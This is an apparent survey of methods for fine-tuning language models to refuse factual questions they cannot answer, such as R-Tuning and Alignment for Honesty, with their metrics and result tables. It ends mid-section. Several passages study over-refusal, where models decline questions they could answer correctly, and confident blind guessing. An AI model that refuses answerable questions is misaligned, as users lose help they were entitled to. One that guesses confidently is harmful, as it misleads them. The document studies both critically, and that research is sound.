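# Methods after R-Tuning for teaching language models to refuse questions they cannot answer

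## R-Tuning and how refusal training is judged

Refusal training methods teach a language model to reply "I don't know", or something similar, when it lacks the answer to a factual question. The model should still answer the questions it can and decline those it would get wrong. Refusing for safety reasons, such as when a user asks for help with a weapon, is a separate subject with its own methods.

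Language models pick up nearly all their factual knowledge in pre-training, where they learn to predict the next word over a very large body of text. Developers then adapt them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusting the model's weights until it tends to reproduce the target reply paired with each prompt. People or other models write these targets, usually without checking whether the model in training has the facts they contain. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) proposed checking first and training the model to express doubt wherever it fails the check. Most later methods keep this outline and change one or more of its steps.

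### Why ordinary fine-tuning produces guesses

One of the R-Tuning test questions was "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" The right answer is Miami, but a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave another city, New York. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain where such answers come from. On a familiar training question, the model can reduce its training error by drawing on what it stored in pre-training. On an unfamiliar one, it has little stored knowledge to use, but it can still reduce its error by learning what sort of reply tends to follow questions it does not recognise. Kang and colleagues call the best such reply an intelligent "blind guess". They define it as the distribution over replies, identical for every question, that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. Under SFT, this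 is the mix of target replies in those examples, so the blind guess is a confident answer if all the targets are.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B. For MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, they chose training data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the trained model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar.

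Kang and colleagues' control experiment matters most for refusal training. It used the same number of "I don't know" targets but assigned them to training questions at random. The resulting model's behaviour did not vary with how familiar a question was. The refusals in the training data therefore have to be paired with the questions that this particular model cannot answer, and a refusal method depends heavily on how well it identifies those questions.

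The same fallback appeared under reinforcement learning, where the trainer scores the model's own replies instead of supplying target replies. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when a refusal also scored −3, and refused when a refusal scored 0.

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know also makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, and that their errors on facts they already knew increase linearly as they learn more unknown examples. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside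 the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy held steady when they trained the model on known facts alone.

Kaplan and colleagues also asked whether a copied habit of always answering could explain the drop. They taught a model up to a million invented facts about places. Accuracy on real known facts fell by as much as 39 points when the places had city-like names, but by at most 4 when they had random codes for names, although the model had practised answering just as much. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-looking names. This result is compatible with the blind guess, and a single training run can do both kinds of damage. Kaplan and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly before training, while the blind guess concerns questions it never could answer.

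A study of ordinary instruction data supports the same conclusion. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each factual claim in the target replies of 3,468 general-purpose training examples. A second model then rewrote the replies to leave out the claims the base model could not recall, and wrote a refusal where too little remained. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original replies refused 4 times, and 36.0% of its claims were supported. The model trained on the rewritten replies refused 252 times, and 56.2% of its claims were supported. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, so the more reliable model was also considerably less informative.

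### The R-Tuning procedure

Before any refusal training, Zhang and colleagues have the model answer every training question once and compare each answer with the answer key. An open question counts as a match if the correct answer appears within the first few tokens (word fragments) of the output, and a multiple-choice question counts as a match if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Questions that match go into a "certain" set and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.

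R-Tuning then writes the training targets in one of two ways. In the main version, *padding*, every question keeps its correct answer. A fixed prompt after the answer asks whether the model is sure that it answered from its internal knowledge, and the target ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. In *replacement*, certain questions keep their answers, and uncertain ones get one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown." Both versions use standard SFT for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The loss is computed on the answer and the expression of certainty, but not on the question.

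A replacement model either answers or refuses, while a padding model always answers. The user then appends the prompt about certainty and measures the probability of "sure". Someone still has to decide how low that probability must be to count as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because replacement discards correct answers that could be used for training, and because a replacement model's answers can't be ranked by confidence.

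Given the work on forgetting, padding carries a risk because it trains the model on correct answers to questions it cannot answer. One epoch probably does little harm, because Kaplan and colleagues found that their models mostly learned the format of the task in the first one or two epochs.

### Average precision and the held-out results

A model could learn to say "unsure" after every question about birthplaces without learning anything general about the limits of its knowledge. Tests on the same kinds of question as the training set would not reveal this. Researchers therefore use held-out testing, in which they keep whole subjects or datasets out of training and test on those. ParaRel, a collection of simple factual questions such as which country a person is a citizen of, covers 31 domains. Zhang and colleagues trained on questions from 15 of them and held out the other 16. They split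 MMLU by subject in the same way.

Their main measure is average precision (AP). Sort a model's *n* answers from most to least confident. Precision, P(k), is the share of the top *k* answers that are correct. Recall, R(k), is the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top *k*. Then, with R(0) = 0,

AP = Σ P(k) × [R(k) − R(k−1)], for k from 1 to n.

In effect, AP averages the precision at each position where a correct answer appears. For example, if two of four answers are correct and they come first, AP is 1. If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, AP is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If both wrong answers come first, AP is about 0.42. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

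| Held-out test | Model | R-Tuning (AP) | Ordinary fine-tuning (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 16 unseen domains | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, unseen subjects | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 67.38 |
| HaluEval-QA, unseen dataset | OpenLLaMA-3B | 73.85 | 72.11 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 77.17 | 76.22 |
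| | LLaMA-13B | 80.36 | 75.73 |

On ParaRel, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with LLaMA-7B but 13 points higher with LLaMA-13B. Most of that 13-point lead comes from a drop in ordinary fine-tuning, which lost 14 points with the larger model while R-Tuning gained less than 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to poorly calibrated confidence in ordinary fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the scores have no error bars and only three models support the trend. The OpenLLaMA-3B scores on MMLU can be disregarded because they are near 25, about what random guessing with meaningless confidence would produce on four-option questions. Sorting answers at random gives an AP close to the model's accuracy.

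The comparison also changes both the training method and the score used to rank answers. Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by their probability for ordinary fine-tuning, but combined that with the probability of "sure" for R-Tuning. Some of the gain may come from having a second signal to rank by.

The R-Tuning paper concludes from these experiments that refusal is a "meta-skill" that is not specific to any task and improves with training on several. The main evidence is the HaluEval-QA rows in the table. The models in those rows were trained on a mixture of five datasets: ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several passages), and WiCE and FEVER (claims to check against evidence). HaluEval-QA was the only set of answerable questions left out of the mixture, and R-Tuning scored 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points higher on it.

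Testing on one unseen dataset can show that the benefit carries over to that dataset, but not that it is independent of the task. HaluEval-QA is also fairly similar to the training mixture. Its questions come with a passage of background knowledge, as HotpotQA's do, so a model can often read the answer instead of recalling it. Supporting the claim that more tasks help would require a comparison with single-task models on HaluEval-QA, which the experiment does not include. R-Tuning's advantage was uneven even on datasets in the mixture. With LLaMA-7B, it scored 54.19 on MMLU and 55.02 on WiCE, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.88 and 65.47.

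Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%. The difference is large, but a model that refused every question would score 100% on this test.

### What R-Tuning left to change

The replacement version refused more often, which reduced the number of correct answers. On the held-out ParaRel domains, LLaMA-13B answered only 30.16% of the questions and got 76.13% of those right, or about 23 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 34 for the starting model. At least 11 questions in every 100 therefore went from a right answer to a refusal or an error. Refusing questions that the model could have answered correctly is called *over-refusal*, and it is later authors' main complaint about R-Tuning.

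Part of the problem is that R-Tuning labels each question using a single answer, so luck plays a large role. If 40% of a model's sampled answers to a question are correct, that question has a 40% chance of entering the certain set. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions still gets a quarter of them into the certain set. Later methods sample several answers or measure how much the samples agree, as Zhang and colleagues did in their own variant, R-Tuning-U.

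The labels are also binary, so the model can say only that it is sure or unsure. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. The labels stay fixed during training, although training changes what the model can answer. A label that was right for the starting model can therefore become stale, meaning that it is wrong for the model being trained.

Developers can also change the training objective. SFT trains the model to copy a reply without indicating how bad the alternatives are. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same question, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The older method first fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then uses its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. With either method, the pairs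 can rank a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, which a single target reply cannot do.

### Scoring correct, wrong and refused answers together

Once a model can refuse, each test question has three possible outcomes: correct, wrong or refused. It is easy to score well on a measure that ignores one of them. A model that answers three easy questions and refuses the rest can have high accuracy on the questions it answers. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out a similar gap in AP, which gives a perfect score both to a model that answers every question correctly and to one that answers half correctly and refuses the other half.

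Their alternative is the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). Write C₁ and W₁ for the percentages of all questions that the starting model gets correct and wrong, and C₂ and W₂ for the same percentages after refusal training. Then

THS = C₂ − W₂ × (C₁ / W₁).

Zhu and colleagues derive THS from a plot with the correct rate on one axis and the wrong rate on the other. The origin, the starting model and the trained model form a triangle, and THS is the signed area of that triangle divided by the area a perfect model would give. Cancelling terms gives the formula above.

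One example is Zhu and colleagues' own method, CRaFT, which filters out training questions whose labels are likely to become outdated. On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct initially answered 66.8% of questions correctly and 33.1% wrongly. After CRaFT, it answered 53.3% correctly and 9.6% wrongly, and refused the remaining 37.1%. Correct answers therefore fell by 13.5 points and wrong answers by 23.5. The ratio C₁/W₁ is 66.8/33.1, or about 2.02, so THS is 53.3 − 9.6 × 2.02, or about 34. Their version of R-Tuning ended at 63.9% correct and 21.6% wrong, for a THS of 20.4. Prompting the original model to admit ignorance gave a THS of 15.6.

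A model that always refuses has C₂ = 0 and W₂ = 0, so its THS is 0. The starting model also scores 0, because C₁ − W₁ × (C₁/W₁) cancels out. So does a model that refuses at random, since refusing 30% of questions this way lowers both rates by 30% and the two terms still cancel. A model scores above 0 only if it chooses what to refuse better than chance, and below 0 if its remaining answers contain a larger proportion of errors than before. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with R-Tuning's labelling rule and tested it on Natural Questions, a held-out set of questions that people had typed into Google. It scored −0.1, about the same as a model that refuses at random.

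THS scores from different models or datasets are hard to compare, because the penalty for a wrong answer depends on how well the starting model did on that dataset. A wrong answer cancels about two correct ones in the MMLU example, but only 0.68 for the same model on Natural Questions, where it began at 40.3% correct and 59.7% wrong. A model can also raise its THS without ever refusing, by learning to answer more questions correctly. Both points show up when the formula is applied to the replacement version of R-Tuning on held-out ParaRel. R-Tuning scores about 8, 15 and 19 for the 3B, 7B and 13B models, while ordinary fine-tuning, which includes no refusals, scores about 12, 14 and 11. By this measure, refusal training hurt the smallest model, made little difference to the middle one and clearly helped the largest.

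### The Refusal Index and how reliable refusals are

THS compares a model with its own earlier state, so it is hard to apply to commercial models whose starting versions nobody outside the company can test. It also changes when a developer makes the same model more or less cautious. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Refusal Index, which is meant to measure whether a model refuses the right questions, regardless of how many it refuses. The work was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

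The index is the Spearman rank correlation, over a set of questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it would get it wrong. A value of 1 means that ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order. A value of 0 means that the two rankings are uncorrelated.

Measuring those probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two runs. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, a new prompt forces it to answer the questions it refused. Each question then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table: refused or answered, right or wrong. The estimate assumes that behind the table lie two normally distributed quantities, a tendency to refuse and a tendency to err, each with a cut-off that matches the observed rates. The correlation ρ that makes the observed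 counts most likely gives the index:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, difficult factual questions, the index agreed well with a much more compute-intensive check that samples each question 100 times (a correlation of 85%). It also stayed fairly stable when Pan and colleagues used four prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. Averaged over five models, the standard deviation across prompts was 9% of the mean for the index, compared with 22% for SimpleQA's F-score and 39% for the refusal rate. The prompts therefore changed how often the models refused but had little effect on how well they chose which questions to refuse.

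Across 16 models, scores on SimpleQA ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, still far from 1. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in scores. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the questions correctly, refused 6% and scored 0.28, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9% correctly, refused 85% and scored 0.52. Pan and colleagues found no strong link between score and model size either. The developer mattered more. Claude models and most Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would predict, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower. This suggests that training choices have a large effect, though a comparison between companies cannot identify which ones.

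The other four datasets cover recall of Wikipedia facts and questions with a misleading, contradictory or incomplete text. Five open-weight models averaged 0.48 on Wikipedia recall and 0.56 when the text stated something false. The average dropped to 0.24 when the supplied documents contradicted each other and to 0.32 when they lacked the answer. The last two averages come from half-and-half mixtures with the Wikipedia questions, because the contradictory and incomplete sets have no correct answers to score against.

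The index is noisier than accuracy and needs more questions to give a stable value. In the SimpleQA results, the score for Gemma-3-12B (0.25) falls outside its own confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.19), so it deserves little weight. All 16 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scores may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

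## Alignment for Honesty: labels taken from ten sampled answers

R-Tuning sorts questions by a single answer to each, so many end up in the wrong set by chance. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to every training question and called the share that was correct the question's expected accuracy. This gives a steadier label than a single answer and also indicates how well the model knows the answer. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of putting that information into the training data.

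### Labels that belong to one version of a model

Yang and colleagues describe alignment, the work of making a model behave as people want, as a series of model versions. Training turns version M_t into the next one:

M_t+1 = f(M_t, v).

Here f is a training method such as SFT, and v is a value function that gives a reply 1 if it meets the goal and 0 otherwise. Each step in the series is a complete round of training, which may include several epochs. The paper's example is Llama 2-Chat, the last of five successive versions.

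When the goal is harmlessness, people can judge a reply without asking what the model knows. Honesty in their sense depends on the model, because the same question can be known to one version and unknown to another. They therefore build v from two functions. The first, c(x, y), sorts a reply *y* to a question *x*: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal. The second, k(x), is 1 if M_t knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't. Then

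v(x, y) = 1 if k(x) × c(x, y) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

A correct answer to a known question gives 1 × 1, and a refusal of an unknown question gives (−1) × (−1), so both have a value of 1. All other combinations have a value of 0, so a correct answer to a question labelled unknown has the same value as a wrong one.

Since k is defined for a particular version of the model, developers can recompute it for M_t+1, relabel the questions and train again. Facts the model lost in the first round would move to the unknown set, and facts it gained would move to the known set. This would correct stale labels between rounds, but not labels that go stale during a training run, which is the problem CRaFT addresses. However, Yang and colleagues ran only one round in their main experiments and left multi-round measures to future work.

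No published study appears to have repeated the relabelling and retraining over several rounds, so it is unclear whether the labels would stabilise. They may drift towards "unknown", because a sampled refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. If one round made the model too cautious, its expected accuracy would fall on questions it could have answered. The next round would then label more of those questions unknown and make the model even more cautious. Forcing the model to answer while collecting labels would avoid this.

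Two later methods come close to relabelling questions as the model changes. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), each newly trained model helps to produce the training data for the next one. But the questions are incomplete, ambiguous, mistaken or about the future, so they have no proper answer for any model and don't need relabelling.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates its labels much more often, at each step of reinforcement learning. The current model answers a question eight times, and the question counts as known if at least one answer is correct. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. A refusal earns −1 if the question is known and +1 if it is not. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained this way on Natural Questions and tested on BioASQ, a held-out set of biomedical questions. Its wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while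 correct answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%.

This is a strong result, but it can't be credited to the fresh labels alone. The method also has a first stage that partly rewards correct answers only, and the rival methods with fixed labels train the model differently. Gao and colleagues varied the training schedule, the number of samples and the difficulty of the data. Measuring the effect of fresh labels would also require a run with the same rewards and schedule but with labels fixed at the start.

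### Four training sets from the same ten answers

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers from LLaMA2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and built four training sets from the answers. If nine of the ten answers to "Who was the first president of the USA?" are correct, the expected accuracy for that question is 0.9.

The simplest training set, ABSOLUTE, labels each question as known or unknown. A question counts as known if its expected accuracy reaches a threshold, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. The target reply for a known question is one of the model's own correct answers, chosen at random. For an unknown question, it is a fixed apology saying that the model can't provide an answer. The target for the president question is a plain "George Washington", and it would be the same if the model had been right only once or all ten times.

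CONFIDENCE-NUM and CONFIDENCE-VERB keep the same labels and refusals but put a statement of confidence before each answer. CONFIDENCE-NUM uses a number, as in "I'm about 90% confident to answer the question correctly", and CONFIDENCE-VERB uses a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain that". MULTISAMPLE has no threshold. It turns the ten sampled answers into ten training examples, keeping each correct answer and replacing each wrong one with a refusal. The president question therefore appears nine times with a correct answer and once with a refusal.

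| Training set | 9 of 10 correct | 3 of 10 correct | 0 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABSOLUTE | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | Answer, "about 90% confident" | Answer, with 30% confidence | Refusal |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | Answer, phrase of high confidence | Answer, "not completely sure" | Refusal |
| MULTISAMPLE | 9 answers, 1 refusal | 3 answers, 7 refusals | 10 refusals |

These training sets use the model's own answers, so they avoid one risk of R-Tuning's padding version, which trains the model on correct answers it could not produce.

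With ten samples, a threshold of 0.1 means that a question is labelled unknown only if every answer is wrong. This removes most of the errors in R-Tuning's labels that arise when the model happens to give a wrong answer to a question it can often answer. A question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of producing ten wrong answers. But a question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time still has a 65% chance of being labelled known, and ABSOLUTE then trains the model to answer it without any warning. Raising the threshold makes the trained model refuse more often, both on questions it knows and on those it doesn't.

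Gao and colleagues also count a question as known after one correct answer, so their results give some idea of how many samples such a rule needs. With four samples per question, their model answered 32.2% of Natural Questions correctly and refused 56.8%. With eight, it answered 42.7% correctly and refused 40.6%, and increasing to sixteen changed little. They attribute the poor result with four samples to questions that the model could answer but happened to miss every time. The number of samples also affects the reinforcement learning itself, so the figures are only a rough guide for SFT.

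The labels also depend on how the developer decides whether a sampled answer is correct. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It (2026)* compared three rules with one person's judgements of 500 answers from each of two datasets. Exact text matching matched the person's judgement on 63% of answers in one dataset and 71% in the other, while using a second language model as the judge raised this to 93% and 94%.

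The choice of labeling method also affected the model's behavior after training. That work trains Llama 3.2-3B to add an "I don't know" token after its answers to questions labeled unknown. On RefuNQ, a held-out dataset, the model added the token to 45.8% of its correct answers when the labels came from exact matching, and to 19.7% when they came from the language model. Exact matching rejects correct answers that use different words, so it labels too many questions unknown, and the model learns to add the token to correct answers.

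### Prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty

To score a trained model, Yang and colleagues compare its reply to each test question with the reply from the version before training. Each question falls into one of nine cells:

| | Correct before | Wrong before | Refused before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct after** | a | b | c |
| **Wrong after** | d | e | f |
| **Refused after** | g | h | i |

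*Prudence* is the share of questions refused after training, among those that neither version answered correctly:

Prudence = (h + i) / (e + f + h + i).

*Over-conservativeness* is the share of previously correct answers that became refusals:

Over-conservativeness = g / (a + d + g).

The *honesty score* combines them with equal weight:

Honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

All three are usually given as percentages. A model that never refuses scores 0 on both prudence and over-conservativeness, and a model that refuses everything scores 100 on both, so each has an honesty score of 50. Refusing at random makes prudence and over-conservativeness about equal, which also gives a score of about 50. A score of 50, like a THS of 0, therefore means that the model chooses what to refuse no better than chance.

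The honesty score gives equal weight to the known and unknown groups, however large they are. If a model starts with 90 known questions and 10 unknown ones, refusing one more unknown question raises prudence by about 10 points, while refusing one more known question raises over-conservativeness by only about 1. The model can therefore improve its honesty score even if its refusals remove many more correct answers than wrong ones.

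The score also doesn't measure forgetting. If training turns a correct answer into a wrong one (cell d), neither prudence nor over-conservativeness gets worse. Over-conservativeness can even fall, because the model now answers the question wrongly instead of refusing it. Yang and colleagues left forgetting out on purpose, since they regard it as separate from dishonesty, and they report accuracy alongside the other scores. This accuracy figure counts any reply that contains the correct answer, even if the reply also says that the model can't answer.

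### Results on TriviaQA and held-out questions

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on other TriviaQA questions and on three held-out datasets. Non-AmbigQA contains the clearly worded questions from an open version of Natural Questions. PUQA has 1,000 questions about scientific literature published in 2023, which LLaMA2-Chat-13B could not have learned about. PKQA has 1,000 questions that the model could probably answer. Only one component of the honesty score can be measured on each of the last two datasets, so the table gives prudence for PUQA and over-conservativeness for PKQA. The "prompt only" row shows results for the original model with an instruction that it may admit ignorance.

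| | TriviaQA prudence | TriviaQA over-cons. | TriviaQA honesty | Non-AmbigQA prudence | Non-AmbigQA over-cons. | Non-AmbigQA honesty | PUQA prudence | PKQA over-cons. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 19.81 | 5.03 | 57.39 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 30.98 | 9.80 | 60.59 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 47.30 | 12.22 | 67.54 | 87.3 | 5.1 |
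| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 51.11 | 13.62 | 68.74 | 79.9 | 3.6 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 64.73 | 24.37 | 70.18 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

Training on any of the four sets worked better than the prompt on TriviaQA. On Non-AmbigQA, ABSOLUTE's lead over the prompt shrank from 8 points to 3, so only a small benefit from its binary labels carried over. The other three kept much more of their leads. Counting only honesty points above 50, ABSOLUTE kept 56% of its TriviaQA score, CONFIDENCE-NUM kept 72%, and CONFIDENCE-VERB and MULTISAMPLE each kept 78%.

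The scores fell for different reasons. ABSOLUTE refused known questions about as often on both datasets but refused unknown ones far less often, so its prudence score dropped from 47.70 to 30.98. MULTISAMPLE refused nearly as many unknown questions as before, but its over-conservativeness, the percentage of questions it refused among those the original model answered correctly, rose from 15.89 to 24.37. Its honesty score on Non-AmbigQA, 70.18, was still the highest.

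The rise looks less serious as a share of all questions. The original model answered 73.71% of TriviaQA and 49.63% of Non-AmbigQA correctly, so MULTISAMPLE turned about 12 correct answers per 100 questions into refusals on each dataset. Accuracy fell by less, from 73.71% to 68.88% and from 49.63% to 44.26%. Newly correct answers, and replies that included both a refusal and the right answer, must have made up the difference. CONFIDENCE-VERB lost much less accuracy, scoring 73.34% on TriviaQA and 49.54% on Non-AmbigQA.

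The widest gap is on PUQA, where ABSOLUTE refused 34.2% of the unanswerable questions and CONFIDENCE-NUM refused 87.3%. CONFIDENCE-NUM also refused fewer of the easy PKQA questions, 5.1% against 8.0%, so it separated the two datasets better rather than just refusing more often. But the datasets differ in subject as well as difficulty, and a model could tell many of their questions apart by learning to refuse those about scientific papers. A harder test would mix the 2023 papers with famous ones the model knows.

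Yang and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same 8,000 questions, with the correct TriviaQA answers in place of refusals. About a quarter of these questions were probably beyond the model's knowledge. The comparison model's accuracy on PKQA was 87.7%, against 95.9% to 96.8% for the four refusal models. This fits the damage Kaplan and colleagues later measured after fine-tuning models on unknown facts.

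*Alignment for Honesty* concludes that this kind of training transfers, because the models respond differently to known and unknown questions outside TriviaQA. That holds for short factual questions with free-form answers, but transfer to MMLU's multiple-choice questions was weak. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic about SFT as a whole and reported that it often generalised poorly in their experiments.

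### The effect on general helpfulness

A model trained to refuse trivia questions might become less useful for other work. To check, Yang and colleagues gave the models a varied set of requests, including summaries, creative writing and ordinary conversation. Two language models, Auto-J and GPT-4, rated the replies from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Original model | CONFIDENCE-VERB | MULTISAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
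| Auto-J | 5.56 | 5.54 | 5.52 |
| GPT-4 | 8.62 | 8.61 | 8.56 |

The largest drop is 0.06 points. Another table in the same paper gives overall Auto-J scores that differ from these by about 0.3, so the exact values are not very reliable. Still, neither judge found a large loss, and there is little reason to expect one from training on a few thousand trivia questions. The test is weaker evidence about requests that mix writing with factual recall, such as a biography of a little-known person. For such requests, Becker and colleagues found a substantial loss of information when they removed unfamiliar claims from general training data.

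### Whether graded labels explain the better transfer

The three training sets that use expected accuracy all transferred better than ABSOLUTE. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the graded information in those sets, because ABSOLUTE treats a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time the same as one it answers correctly 20% of the time.

This would plausibly matter most on new subjects, because ABSOLUTE may teach the model shortcuts that are of little use outside its training data. It has to separate questions where none of the ten sampled answers is correct from questions where at least one is, a fine distinction near the bottom of the scale. If the model has no clear internal signal at that point, it can reduce its training error by learning which topics or phrasings in TriviaQA tend to come with refusals. Graded targets vary across the whole range, so they give the model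 more reason to rely on how familiar a question is, which it can do in any subject. Kang and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model's replies can shift gradually with familiarity.

The experiments don't isolate this cause, and MULTISAMPLE is the hardest case to interpret. It has ten times as many examples as ABSOLUTE. Although Yang and colleagues trained on it for one epoch instead of two, the model still processed five times as many examples in total. A larger share of them were refusals, because MULTISAMPLE includes refusals to questions that ABSOLUTE treats as known.

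MULTISAMPLE's effective threshold is probably different as well. SFT pushes a model towards the mix of replies in its training data, so if seven of a question's ten targets are refusals, a well-fitted model would refuse about 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. It would then tend to refuse whenever refusals outnumber answers, which means whenever expected accuracy is below about 0.5, compared with ABSOLUTE's threshold of 0.1. This stricter cut-off may explain some of MULTISAMPLE's higher prudence and over-conservativeness. A fairer test would raise ABSOLUTE's threshold until both models refused equally often.

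CONFIDENCE gives a cleaner comparison because it differs from ABSOLUTE only in the statement before each answer. The questions, threshold and refusals are the same. But the statement adds both information about expected accuracy and a habit of writing about confidence before answering. The habit alone might help, since the model produces more text, and so does more computation, before it answers. Yang and colleagues mention this extra computation as a possible reason for CONFIDENCE-VERB's high accuracy. Shuffling the confidence statements among the known questions would separate the two effects, much as Kang and colleagues did when they assigned refusals at random. It is also unclear whether the stated confidence is accurate, because the scoring counted only refusals and correct answers.

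Later work makes the case for graded labels somewhat stronger. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* keeps the same "I don't know" targets and changes only how much each example counts in training. With *s* as the share of five sampled answers that are correct, the weight is

w = (5s + 1) / 6.

A fully known question has a weight of 1 and an unknown one a weight of 1/6. Compared with equal weights, these weights reduced the share of correct answers marked "I don't know" from 22.3% to 11.4% on HaluEval, from 41.8% to 21.6% on the medical questions of MedQA, and from 8.0% to 3.7% on the science questions of SciQ. The marks were also more accurate, as the share of them that fell on wrong answers rose from 88.1% to 92.1% on HaluEval, from 86.5% to 91.2% on MedQA, and from 71.9% to 78.3% on SciQ.

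Even this comparison changes more than the grading. Every example with an "I don't know" target has *s* = 0, so the formula cuts its influence to a sixth of that of a fully known question. Even if all known questions had the same weight, a model trained this way would probably use the mark less often and only in the clearest cases. The comparison also covers only datasets used in training. On held-out data, the same work compares the full method with R-Tuning, and the share of correct answers marked "I don't know" fell from 73.3% to 19.7% on RefuNQ and from 70.7% to 17.1% on SelfAware. However, the two methods also use different labelling rules.

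An and Xu (2025) report the closest held-out test in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. Like MULTISAMPLE, their method labels each sampled answer separately, but it takes the labels from agreement between answers instead of an answer key. They compared it with a method that gives the whole question one label, and trained both on ParaRel by reinforcement learning. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for refusing unknown ones.

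| Model and labels | ParaRel (training dataset) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, one label per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama3-8B, one label per answer | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one label per question | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one label per answer | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

Finer labels made little difference on ParaRel, where they slightly lowered Qwen's score, but scores with them were 4 to 12 points higher on every held-out dataset. Yang and colleagues also found a larger benefit away from the training data. An and Xu also reward their model separately for correct answers, which may account for part of this gain. On ParaRel, the Llama model with one label per answer got 59.4% of the questions right, up from 48.8% before training, so it had learned to answer more questions correctly as well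 as to judge its own answers.

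## Labels from agreement between samples, without an answer key

R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty* both check a model's answers against an answer key, but many collections of questions don't have one. Developers can instead ask the model the same question several times, then label the question known if the answers agree and unknown if they don't. A model that stored a fact in pre-training will usually give the same answer each time, while guesses tend to vary because there are many possible wrong answers. However, if a model repeats the same wrong answer, this method labels the question known.

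### R-Tuning-U

Zhang and colleagues tried this rule in a variant of their own method, R-Tuning-U. The model answers each training question ten times at temperature 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness to its choice of words. They then compute the entropy of the answers:

u = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a).

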